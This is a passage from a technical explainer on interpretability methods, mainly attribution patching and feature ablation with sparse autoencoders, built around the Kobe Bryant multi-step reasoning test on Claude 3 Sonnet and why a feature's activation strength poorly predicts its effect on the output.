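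Templeton and colleagues suggested AtP* as a way to improve their feature scores, but its correction for attention saturation doesn't carry over completely. A feature in the middle of the residual stream can affect the queries and keys of every later attention layer, so recomputing the attention weights in only the next layer may leave saturation uncorrected in the rest.

### Gradients along the path

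Another approach is to measure the slope at several points between the feature's current activation and zero. Integrated gradients averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the total change:

$$L(a) - L(0) = a\int_0^1 L'(ta)\,dt$$

With infinitely many points, this is exact for any smooth curve. In the $6a/(1+a)$ example, ten points at the midpoints of ten equal steps give 3.98, and the true effect is 4. Marks and colleagues also used ten points, which considerably improved their estimates for the early layers.

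The calculation is exact for one feature if everything else at that layer stays fixed, but then each feature needs its own set of runs. Turning all the features down together requires only one set, but a feature's score may then not equal the effect of removing it alone. For example, if the logit difference is $4ab$ and both activations are 1, removing either feature alone lowers it by 4. Turning both down together gives each feature a score of 2, and these scores add up to the effect of removing both.

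A second-order correction uses the curvature at the starting point as well as the slope. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, the estimate becomes

$$\mathrm{effect}_j \approx f_j(x)\,(g\cdot d_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}f_j(x)^2\, d_j^{\top} H\, d_j$$

In the example, the correction adds 0.89 and raises the estimate from 1.33 to 2.22. Moving towards zero in five steps and correcting at each one gives 3.78. The correction doesn't require computing all of $H$, which would be enormous, because a second backward pass gives the product of $H$ with a single direction.

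In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this correction on attention heads and neurons in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to a change, and hardly any from the patched neuron's own curve. Corrections based on that curve alone made the estimates worse. The table shows their results for two kinds of task: working out which of two named people receives something, and completing a fact. The percentages are average errors for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, relative to the range of true effects.

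| Model and task | Attribution | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On facts, which matter most for a question like the one about Bryant, even five steps helped little. These tests replaced a prompt token with a random one, which may disturb the model more than removing one feature does, so the errors for features could be smaller.

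Compute also limits the use of these refinements. By Zhang and Wang's count, the basic correction takes two backward passes for each component, and integrated gradients with ten points takes ten. An ablation takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, so running the ablation is usually better for a single feature on a single prompt.

The size of the correction relative to the original estimate can still help explain a failure. Zhang and Wang use this ratio as a reliability score and treat values above 0.3 as a warning. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution, which understated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's score was 1.32. In a test on Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

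### What the alternative token changes

An attribution score depends on both the answer token and the alternative token. Differentiation is linear, so a feature's score for Sacramento minus Albany is its score for Sacramento alone minus its score for Albany alone.

Two features with invented effects show how much this matters. The California feature adds 1 to the logits of Sacramento and Oakland, both in California. The Capitals feature adds 1.5 to the logits of Sacramento and Albany, both state capitals. Neither feature affects the logit of "the".

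| Feature | Sacramento − Albany | Sacramento − Oakland | Sacramento − "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Capitals | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Using Albany as the alternative answer isolates the choice of state, while using Oakland isolates the choice of a capital over another city in the same state. With "the" as the alternative, both features score well, as does any other feature that makes the model name a city. A researcher who used only Oakland could wrongly conclude that California played no part in the answer. The same is true of ablation, which measures the same logit difference.

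Templeton and colleagues saw this in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they used some alternative tokens, the top features related broadly to trivia questions or geographical locations. They suspected these features steered the model towards naming a city instead of continuing with something true but uninformative, such as "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball".

They also describe comparing Sacramento's logit with the average logit of all tokens, which avoids picking one rival but filters out fewer of these general features. Using the log-probability of Sacramento alone brings back saturation. If the model already gives Sacramento a probability of 0.99, a small increase in its logit raises the log-probability by only a hundredth as much. Every feature that supports the answer then gets a tiny score, however much the model relies on it.

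### Screening by attribution, confirming by ablation

In practice, researchers use attribution to decide which features to ablate:

1. Choose the answer and the alternative token, run the prompt, and compute the gradient.
2. Score every active feature at every token, along with the error terms.
3. Rank the features by the absolute value of their scores, so that those working against the answer also appear.
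4. Ablate them one at a time from the top of the list, and report the measured effects.
5. Test some of the low-ranked features as well.

Templeton and colleagues often filtered features this way. In their two main case studies, they ablated every active feature and found a correlation of about 0.8 between the estimates and the measured effects.

The last step matters because the ablations in step 4 can reveal features that attribution overrated, but not important features that it missed, since those are never ablated. To look for such misses, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to estimate how likely it is that a large effect was missed.

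Ablating some features can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a given prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They measured a small, representative sample exactly and added its median error to the estimates for all the unmeasured components. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the top of the list. Each component's error also tended to recur across prompts of the same kind. On factual completions, corrections learned from a few prompts cut the error in components' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%. They tested neurons and attention heads, so we don't yet know whether errors for SAE features are as regular.

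When attribution and ablation disagree, the ablation is the better guide to what happens without the feature, but the attribution may still reflect a real contribution. In the earlier partial-redundancy example, where the logit difference is $4\max(a,b)$ with $a=1$ and $b=0.8$, removing the first feature lowers the logit difference by only 0.8. Its attribution is 4, which equals the drop from removing both features. Nanda noticed something similar in GPT-2 Small, where attribution highlighted heads that other heads compensate for when they are removed. A feature with a high attribution and a small ablation effect is therefore worth ablating again together with its likely backups.

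## The Kobe Bryant test on Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied attribution and ablation to the sentence about Kobe Bryant, in what they called a proof of concept. If a model answers a question in several steps, some of its features might represent the results of those steps, and removing these features should make the answer less likely. For this prompt they ablated every active feature, so they could compare the attribution estimates with a complete set of measured effects.

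### The five features with the largest effects

The test used the public version of Claude 3 Sonnet at the time, which had been fine-tuned to act as an assistant. The features came from the smallest of the three dictionaries, which had 1,048,576 entries and covered the residual stream halfway through the model. About 2% of these entries were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 65% in the largest dictionary.

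The full prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The output measure was the logit of Sacramento minus the logit of Albany, the capital of New York. The table lists the five features with the largest ablation effects. The top five features by attribution were the same, but in a different order.

| Feature | Text that activates it strongly | Does the prompt name it? |
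|---|---|---|
| Kobe Bryant | Articles and discussions that mention him | Yes |
| California | Text about the state, especially after the word "California" | No |
| Capitals | Mentions of capital cities, such as Rabat and Tbilisi | Yes |
| Los Angeles | Local phone numbers and web addresses, news about the city's traffic | No |
| Los Angeles Lakers | Conversations about the team and its games | No |

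Only the California, Los Angeles and Lakers features could represent unstated steps. The other two could matter just because the model has to represent the question's subject and the information requested.

The California feature responds more strongly to text that follows the word "California" than to the word itself. It may therefore represent that a passage is about California, which would make it a suitable intermediate step for a prompt that never mentions the state. The Los Angeles feature may work in a similar way. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) asked why this feature is more active on the later digits of a phone number than on the area code, when only the area code is specific to Los Angeles. The model may identify the location from the area code, and the feature may then carry that information forward to the later digits.

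The capitals feature is a surprising entry on the list because Albany is also a capital. Removing the feature must have reduced Sacramento's lead over Albany. We would expect this if later layers combine "capital" with "California" to get "Sacramento". Suppose the lead were $2pq$, where $p$ is the activation of the capitals feature and $q$ is the activation of the California feature. If both are 1, removing either feature lowers the lead from 2 to 0, although neither feature gives Sacramento any lead on its own. A less interesting explanation is that the decoder direction of the capitals feature happens to favour Sacramento over Albany. Ablating one feature at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

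### Activation was a poor guide to effect

The Lakers feature ranked 70th among the active features by activation strength, and the California feature ranked 97th. The Los Angeles feature, which Templeton and colleagues also call an area-code feature, ranked 162nd. All three were among the top five by ablation effect.

Templeton and colleagues also found that three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions. At least 162 features were active on the prompt, so ten chosen at random from them would on average have included at most $10 \times 10/162 \approx 0.6$ of the ten with the largest effects. Activation therefore identified the features with the largest effects better than chance, but much less well than attribution.

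The same difference appeared across all the active features on this prompt and on a simpler one about a man called John. The correlation with measured ablation effects was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line prediction from attribution would explain about 66% of the variation in ablation effects, compared with a little over 1% for activation. A few features with very large effects can dominate a correlation like this, but attribution was also the better predictor in the comparison of the top ten features.

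A feature was often active at several tokens, but ablating it had a noticeable effect at only some of them.

### Asking a different question about the same player

The California feature might have been important only because the prompt was about Bryant, regardless of the question. To check this, Templeton and colleagues kept Bryant in the prompt and changed the question. The new prompt began "The biggest rival of the team for which Kobe Bryant played basketball" and left the model to name the rival. The expected answer was the Boston Celtics, so they measured effects on "Boston".

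The two features with the largest ablation effects were those for Kobe Bryant and the Lakers, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This matches how a person would reason, because finding the rival requires knowing Bryant's team but not the state it plays in.

The result makes it unlikely that the California and Los Angeles features mattered in the first prompt simply because the model associates those places with Bryant. It also supports the features' names. Researchers named the features after the text that activates them, and the features' effects on the two questions fit those names as well.

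However, the control can't show whether later layers used the California feature to look up a capital or the feature directly raised Sacramento's logit, because in both cases the feature would have little effect on "Boston". A low ablation effect also doesn't show whether the feature was inactive on the rival question or active without affecting the answer.

One way to look for direct effects on the output is to examine the model's weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits. This shows which tokens the feature would promote if no later layer changed its contribution. In two of Google's Gemma-2 models, features that promoted a coherent group of tokens were common in the early and late layers and less common in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model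 from Meta, the share of such features rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last one. If Claude 3 Sonnet is similar, most features halfway through the model probably affect the output mainly through later layers, though the California feature could be an exception.

### A simpler inference about sadness

The simpler prompt was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. Templeton and colleagues compared the logit of "sad" with that of "happy". The model has to infer John's mood from what he says, but it doesn't need to recall a fact about the world.

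The same two features ranked highest by both attribution and ablation. One responds to people who want or need to be alone and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to expressions of sadness and grief and was active on "John feels". The prompt doesn't mention sadness, so the second feature is the better candidate for an intermediate step.

The most active features were less helpful here too. Several responded mainly to the special token that marks the start of the text. Excluding those, the feature with the highest average activation was again the one for wanting to be alone. The next two responded to "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and to the word "alone". These features accurately reflect the wording of the prompt but don't explain why the model would predict "sad" over "happy".

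Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model had partly worked out John's mood by the middle layer and would process his statement further in later layers. They inferred this because both features still affected the answer. If the sadness feature had already captured everything that mattered about the statement, removing the other feature at that layer should have made no difference.

### Which of the four conditions the test meets

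An intermediate step has to be present, depend on an earlier step, affect the output, and carry some of the earlier step's influence on the output.

The California, Los Angeles and Lakers features were active on the Bryant prompt. The main doubt is whether their names are accurate at the activation strengths observed. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against naming features after their strongest examples. Using Anthropic's own scoring, it estimates that in most cases where the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had found that features are less specific when weakly active, though often still related to their main subject. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

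The California feature's rank of 97th doesn't necessarily mean it was weak by its own standards, because the ranking compares it with other features on the same prompt, and some features may have much higher activations in general. The rival question also gives some reason to trust the feature names. If the California feature responded to something unrelated to the state, it would be odd for it to matter when the question was about a state but not when it was about a team.

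The evidence that the California, Los Angeles and Lakers features depend on the earlier step is indirect. None of those words appear in the prompt, so the model must have produced the features from something else, and Bryant's name is by far the most likely source. A direct test would keep the question and replace Bryant with a New York player. The rival question instead kept Bryant and changed what was asked about him.

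The ablations show most clearly that the features affect the output. Ablation can create unusual combinations of features, so the results still call for caution, but general disruption wouldn't easily explain why removing the California feature mattered for the state question and not for the rival question.

The experiment didn't test mediation. It never changed the player while holding the California feature at its old value, so we can't tell how much of Bryant's influence on "Sacramento" ran through that feature. The model might also have learned a direct association between Bryant and Sacramento. For instance, his team regularly played the Sacramento Kings, so the two names often appear together in sports writing.

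### Why the test doesn't show that Lakers leads to California

The five features all came from the same layer, so the experiment did not measure whether one produced another. It therefore does not show that the model went step by step from Bryant to the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and finally Sacramento.

The results are hard to reconcile with a simple chain that has already reached California by the middle layer. Suppose early layers set the California feature's activation $c$ equal to the Lakers feature's activation $l$, and later layers use only $c$, so that the logit difference is $3c$. With both activations at 1, removing California at the middle layer lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. Removing Lakers at the middle layer has no effect, because the early layers have already used it to set $c$. Ablation would therefore make the Lakers feature look irrelevant even though it is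 the only source of the California feature.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the Lakers feature did have a large effect, and so did the Kobe Bryant feature. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Later layers might still have been working out the state. The Lakers feature could then have strengthened a representation of California further on in the model.
- The Lakers feature might have supported Sacramento by a separate route that didn't involve California.
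- The decoder directions of the two features might overlap. If they had a cosine similarity of 0.3, subtracting a Lakers contribution of length 4 would also remove 1.2 from the activity along the California direction.

Only the first of these involves a step from Lakers to California, and several could be true at once. If later layers were still identifying the state, the computation was only partly complete at the middle layer, much as Templeton and colleagues suggested for John's mood.

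Ablating features together would narrow down the possibilities. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neural activity on both sides of a motor area in its brain predicts the movement. Researchers tested whether each side maintained this activity alone or whether the two supported each other. When they briefly silenced one side, the activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it hadn't recovered by the end of the waiting period. This suggested that either side could maintain the plan and help restore it in the other.

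For the Bryant prompt, researchers could remove the Lakers and California features separately and then together. If the joint effect equalled the sum of the separate effects, the features would appear to contribute independently. A larger joint effect would suggest that each can partly replace the other, as the two sides of the mouse's brain did. A smaller one would suggest that each feature has a larger effect when the other is present. Showing that the Lakers feature leads to the California feature would also require measuring how removing one feature changes another in a later layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) made such links easier to study by using transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate the model's MLP layers.

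### How representative the example was

Templeton and colleagues described the Bryant prompt as a somewhat cherry-picked example. The result depended partly on the choice of Albany as the alternative token. On some other prompts, the leading features mainly represented the input or the output and revealed no interesting steps between them. The paper doesn't report how many prompts worked and how many didn't, so the experiment shows that features representing intermediate steps can be found, but not how often.

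Templeton and colleagues suspected that on the unsuccessful prompts, most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer. In preliminary results, autoencoders trained on other layers did reveal intermediate steps. This explanation is plausible because a model could finish an easy inference early or leave a hard one until late. But there are other possible reasons for finding no intermediate features in one layer. The dictionary may not contain the right feature, and Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small to include all of the model's features. The model may also have answered through a shortcut, in which case there was no intermediate step to find.

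The measurements also apply only to the prompts on which they were made. Liu and Deng likewise describe the 2024 analysis as specific to its inputs. The California feature might play the same role in questions about other Californian athletes, or about the state's governor or largest city, but the experiment tested neither. Testing this would require many questions of each kind, chosen before anyone had seen which features were important.

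Researchers outside Anthropic couldn't repeat the test on the same model because they had no access to its internal activity. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, so checked two of the 2024 paper's broader claims on Llama-3.1-8B, using publicly available autoencoders. They found interpretable features and steered the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Their study concerned interpretability and steering, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Bryant result. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on July 21, 2025 (*Model deprecations*).

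## Why the strongest features are often not the most important

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the Lakers, California and Los Angeles features had some of the largest effects on the output for the Bryant prompt, although dozens of other features were more active. In the attribution formula, a feature's estimated effect depends on both its activation and how sensitive the output is to it, so a less active feature can have a larger estimated effect if the output is much more sensitive to it.

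### Activation times sensitivity

The attribution formula multiplies the two:

$$\mathrm{effect}_j \approx \underbrace{f_j(x)}_{\text{activation}} \times \underbrace{(g\cdot d_j)}_{\text{sensitivity}}$$

Sensitivity is the change in the logit difference for each extra unit of activation. Suppose a feature for the word "basketball" has an activation of 8 and a sensitivity of 0.05, while the California feature has an activation of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 2. Removing the "basketball" feature lowers the logit difference by about $8 \times 0.05 = 0.4$. Removing the California feature lowers it by about $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The "basketball" feature is almost nine times as strong, but the California feature has 4.5 times the effect.

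Comparing activations across features only makes sense if their decoder directions have the same length, because halving a feature's activation and doubling the length of its direction leaves its contribution to the residual stream unchanged. Templeton and colleagues therefore scaled every direction to length 1 and adjusted the activations to match. The activation is then the length of the feature's contribution, and the sensitivity is $|g|\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the gradient $g$ and the feature's direction.

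A very strong feature can have little effect on a particular choice between two tokens if its direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, as most directions are in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in absolute value. The choice would be about 19 times as sensitive to a feature with a cosine of 0.3. Feature directions aren't random, so this comparison is only a rough illustration.

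In the True/False experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Tiwari and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the output's sensitivity to a feature and the feature's average activation. Features that activated strongly therefore had hardly more influence per unit of activation than features that activated weakly.

Changing the alternative answer from Albany to Oakland changes the sensitivities but not the activations, so a ranking of features by activation can't be right for both comparisons.

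### What strong features do instead

When Templeton and colleagues searched for features by running a single prompt, the most active ones often reflected syntax, punctuation or specific words. Such features may help with other predictions. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so a feature at "Kobe" might help predict "Bryant" and have no use after that. Other features may matter for the final token but promote Sacramento and Albany equally.

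Some features are active on so much text that they carry little information about any particular prompt. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some tracked the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence, and others tracked parts of speech. A few represented a part of the residual stream that is large but has little direct influence on which token comes next. Removing one pair of these made the model's predictions more confident, mostly by changing the rescaling before the logits. Features like these have real functions, but those functions don't include choosing between specific answers, such as two state capitals.

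How often a feature is active can be just as misleading a guide to its importance as how strong it is. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared 20 autoencoders of four designs. In three of the designs, features that were rarely active were more likely to be causally important. The exception was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations at each token and so ties a feature's frequency to its strength.

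The words of the prompt enter the residual stream directly, but the model has to derive an inferred concept such as California from Bryant's name, perhaps over several layers. Halfway through, it may have built only a weak version of the concept. Later layers can still respond strongly because they multiply the residual stream by their weights. If a later neuron multiplies the California feature's activation by 20, an activation of 0.9 adds 18 to that neuron's input. California also distinguishes Sacramento from Albany, whereas the word "basketball" would be the same in a question about a New York player. This explanation fits the result in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the 2024 experiment didn't test it.

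### What activations alone cannot determine

A more careful method is to record activations on many prompts and look for features that rise and fall with the output. Guo and colleagues proved that even this generally isn't enough to determine what an intervention would do.

A small example shows why. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One prompt produces the activity (1, 5) and a logit difference of 2, and another produces (3, 5) and a logit difference of 6. The formula $L = 2x_1$ fits both prompts, but so does

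$$L = 2x_1 + t\,(x_2 - 5)$$

for any number $t$, because $x_2 - 5$ is zero on both. Now take a feature that points along the second coordinate and has an activation of 5 on both prompts. Removing it changes $x_2$ from 5 to 0 and changes the logit difference by $-5t$. This could be any number, positive or negative, and the recorded data would look the same.

Proposition 1 in the paper extends this to any number of prompts. Let $V$ be the space of directions in which the recorded activity differs between prompts. If the average change made by an intervention lies even partly outside $V$, the records are compatible with any value of the intervention's average first-order effect, so no correlation, probe or statistical test based only on those records can determine the effect's size or even its sign.

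The limitation applied to almost every intervention in their data. They compared prompts within groups that shared the same task, answer and length. The groups used for evaluation had at most 11 prompts each, so the prompts in a group could differ from one another in at most 10 independent directions, out of hundreds or thousands in the residual stream. For a typical steering intervention, nearly all of the change lay outside those directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, but researchers with access to the model can compute its gradient, which in the example measures $t$ directly.

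### Three sources of error

Activations can also mislead when the prompts do vary in the right directions. Guo and colleagues examined a standard way of turning a correlation into a prediction. They fitted a straight line, a linear probe, to the output as a function of one feature's score, and used the line to predict the effect of an intervention. Call this prediction $\rho$, and let $\alpha$ be the attribution averaged over prompts. Their Theorem 1 splits the gap exactly:

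$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

$$s = \rho - v\cdot\bar g, \qquad c = (v - \bar\delta)\cdot\bar g, \qquad e = \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta-\bar\delta)\cdot(g-\bar g)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change an intervention makes to the activity on one prompt, and $g$ is the gradient on that prompt. A bar or $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts. The vector $v$ is the change in activity that would normally accompany the same change in the feature's score, estimated from differences between prompts.

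The Stein residual $s$ appears when the output is a curved function of the feature's activation $a$. Suppose the output is $6a/(1+a)$ and two prompts have activations of 1 and 5. The outputs are 3 and 5, so a line through them has a slope of 0.5. The local slopes are 1.5 and 0.17, which average 0.83, so the line understates the average first-order effect of a one-unit increase by 0.33.

The omitted-variable term $c$ appears when other activity changes along with the feature. Suppose the "basketball" and Lakers features always have equal activations, and each unit of the Lakers feature adds 1 to the output while the "basketball" feature adds nothing. A line fitted to the "basketball" feature has a slope of 1, so it wrongly predicts that strengthening this feature alone will raise the output. The term also covers cases where the probe uses only the final token but the ablation also removes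 the feature from earlier tokens.

The edit-gradient covariance $e$ appears when the size of the change and the output's sensitivity vary together across prompts. Suppose a feature's activation is 4 and the output's sensitivity to it is 1 on half the prompts, and both are 0 on the other half. Multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, but removing the feature lowers the output by 2 on average. Steering by a fixed amount avoids this error because the change is the same on every prompt. For ablations in real models, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages in 17% to 52% of cases, depending on the model.

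### How the predictions compared with real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested four models, each with an autoencoder on the residual stream at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic, and they measured effects on the log-probability of the answer. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether removing a single feature would raise or lower that log-probability, when the removal had any effect. The last column comes from steering and gives the median size of the attribution as a share of the effect the probe predicted.

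| Model | Gradient: correct sign | Probe: correct sign | Attribution as a share of the probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

The probe did worse than a coin toss because it often predicted no change, which counted as an error. It used only the final token, so it predicted zero for any feature that was inactive there. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to probes in general. In a follow-up analysis, probes that averaged over all token positions almost never predicted zero, but their predictions still had the opposite sign from the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases.

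One of their examples is close to the Bryant question. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had selected 39 features for this task and ranked them by how closely their activations were linked to the output. Removing the top-ranked feature changed the activity by a vector of length 97 but raised the probability only to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd changed the activity by a vector of length 24 and raised the probability to 0.403. Per unit of activity removed, the lower-ranked feature had more than 50 times the effect on the log-probability. The gradient closely predicted both effects on the log-probability.

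Removing either feature made "Turkish" more likely, so both had been making that answer less likely. The example shows that a mismatch can happen, but not how often, because its selection rule required the features chosen by attribution to have larger effects than those chosen by the statistical method.

A broader test covered 28 combinations of model and task. In each, the researchers steered the candidate features, using steps as large as each feature's highest observed activation, and identified the one with the largest response. Attribution ranked this feature first in 16 combinations, the statistical method in 3, and the size of the probe's slope in 1. Random choice would have picked it in about 3.

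### Removing features that are equally active

If a feature's effect depended mainly on how active it is, removing equally active features should do about equal damage. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested this with sets of features in Gemma-2-2B on four tasks: copying a word from earlier in the prompt, assigning labels to sets of words, applying rules about made-up categories, and translating words. For each task, the researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and across nearly all variants of the prompt. They removed these features together at the final token, then did the same with 20 control sets of similarly active features.

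The experiment covered three autoencoder designs, for 12 combinations of task and design. In all 12, removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls did on average. The largest difference was on the labelling task, in the nine-feature ablation described earlier. The smallest was on one copying test, where accuracy was 95.7% with the selected features removed and 98.3% with the controls removed. The selected and control features were similarly active, so most of the difference must come from how later layers responded to them.

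Liu and Deng ran a similar comparison on single features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the models' weights to find features that should promote a coherent group of tokens, and paired each with a control of matched size that was active at the same token. Removing the chosen feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the control did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The tests favoured large effects because each used the prompt that activated the chosen feature most and measured the token that feature was expected to promote.

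A very strong signal can also produce a large ablation effect for a reason unrelated to the question. Many models have massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder often rebuilds this signal from several features whose other contributions cancel out. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions.

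Which features were involved depended on the autoencoder's random initialisation. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a second autoencoder trained on the same data. The problem mostly disappeared in autoencoders that penalise total activation, which is how Templeton and colleagues trained theirs. A large ablation effect from a very strong feature is still worth checking against a second autoencoder.

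### Features that detect inputs and features that drive outputs

The texts that activate a feature are evidence about what its encoder responds to, which may not match the effect of what its decoder direction adds to the residual stream. An ablation tests that effect.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, defined a score for each role. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, the researchers greatly strengthened the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability and rank of the most favoured of the 20 tokens.

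One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, but strengthening it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it by a suitable amount produced fluent text about a girl's hair.

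In samples of 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few features had both high input scores and high output scores. High input scores were typical in the first half of each model, and high output scores in the last third. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the average number of listed tokens in the steered text roughly doubled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that how well a feature's activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best criterion for choosing features for steering.

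These scores are less useful for finding intermediate steps. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have intermediate roles. A California feature could be one example. The words on its list might be "California" and "Californian", but in the Bryant prompt it would help a later layer find "Sacramento". The output score would not measure that contribution, but attribution and ablation on that prompt would.

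Some features have most of their effect through attention. Liu and Deng looked for features whose decoder directions strongly affected the queries or keys of the next layer's attention heads. Removing those that affected queries typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing controls did. For keys, the factor was between 9 and 37. Such a feature could determine whether information about Bryant reaches the end of the sentence, even if it promotes no recognisable word.

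### When activation is a useful guide

Activation is still half of the product. Removing an inactive feature does nothing, so checking which features are active reduces a dictionary of a million entries to a few hundred candidates at each token. Beyond that, its usefulness depends on how much sensitivities vary. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum:

$$\log|\mathrm{effect}_j| \approx \log f_j(x) + \log|g\cdot d_j|$$

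If every feature had the same sensitivity, ranking by activation would be the same as ranking by estimated effect. Suppose instead that log activation and log sensitivity are uncorrelated, and that log sensitivity has three times the standard deviation of log activation. The correlation between log activation and log effect is then $1/\sqrt{1+3^2} \approx 0.32$. Ranking by activation would still be somewhat informative, but it would often put the wrong features at the top.

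Activation can help identify important features when combined with other evidence. Tiwari and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 16 features related to their truth probe. Removing the features whose directions aligned best with the probe flipped 6.1% of the model's answers, while removing features chosen by both alignment and activation flipped 17.6%. Alignment alone doesn't show whether a feature is active on a given prompt, and an inactive feature contributes nothing there.

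More elaborate statistics can also find features that matter. When Guo and colleagues removed sets of features on new prompts, the sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by simple correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution also did better than the statistical method from the Turkey example in 23 of the 28, but its average advantage was so uncertain that there may be no real difference. They recommend using such statistics to find candidate features, and using interventions or gradients to support claims about what those features do.

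Activation is also the natural measure of what the model represents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" was the one for that bridge. To find features for less obvious concepts, Templeton and colleagues looked for those active on every prompt in a set about the concept and inactive on contrasting prompts. This excludes many features that reflect only the wording of one prompt, but not those tied to wording shared by the whole set. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting certain tokens into unrelated text activated many of them, and paraphrasing the reasoning could suppress them.

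A weakly active feature can be decisive, but it is often harder to name, because researchers name features from the texts that activate them most. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 texts. If the California feature can reach an activation of 10, we learn little from those texts about what an activation of 0.9 means. It could be a partly formed representation of the state, or a response to something loosely connected with it. Reading texts that activate the feature at about 0.9 would help show which.

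Even when a feature's name is accurate, we can't predict from it what removing the feature will do. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed the same feature in many contexts and found that the logit changes rarely pointed in one consistent direction. Features involved in facts about cities and countries had more regular effects than features for copying or following rules, but even those effects usually varied along several directions. For a prompt like the one about Bryant, the sensitivity therefore has to be measured on that prompt, not averaged over others.

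## Joining features into a chain: the Dallas, Texas, Austin graph

To show that a model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, researchers have to measure how the Dallas features affect the Texas features, as well as how each affects the answer. The Bryant experiment measured only effects on the answer. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published a method for estimating how features throughout a model affect one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in October 2024.

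### Why transcoders make features easier to connect

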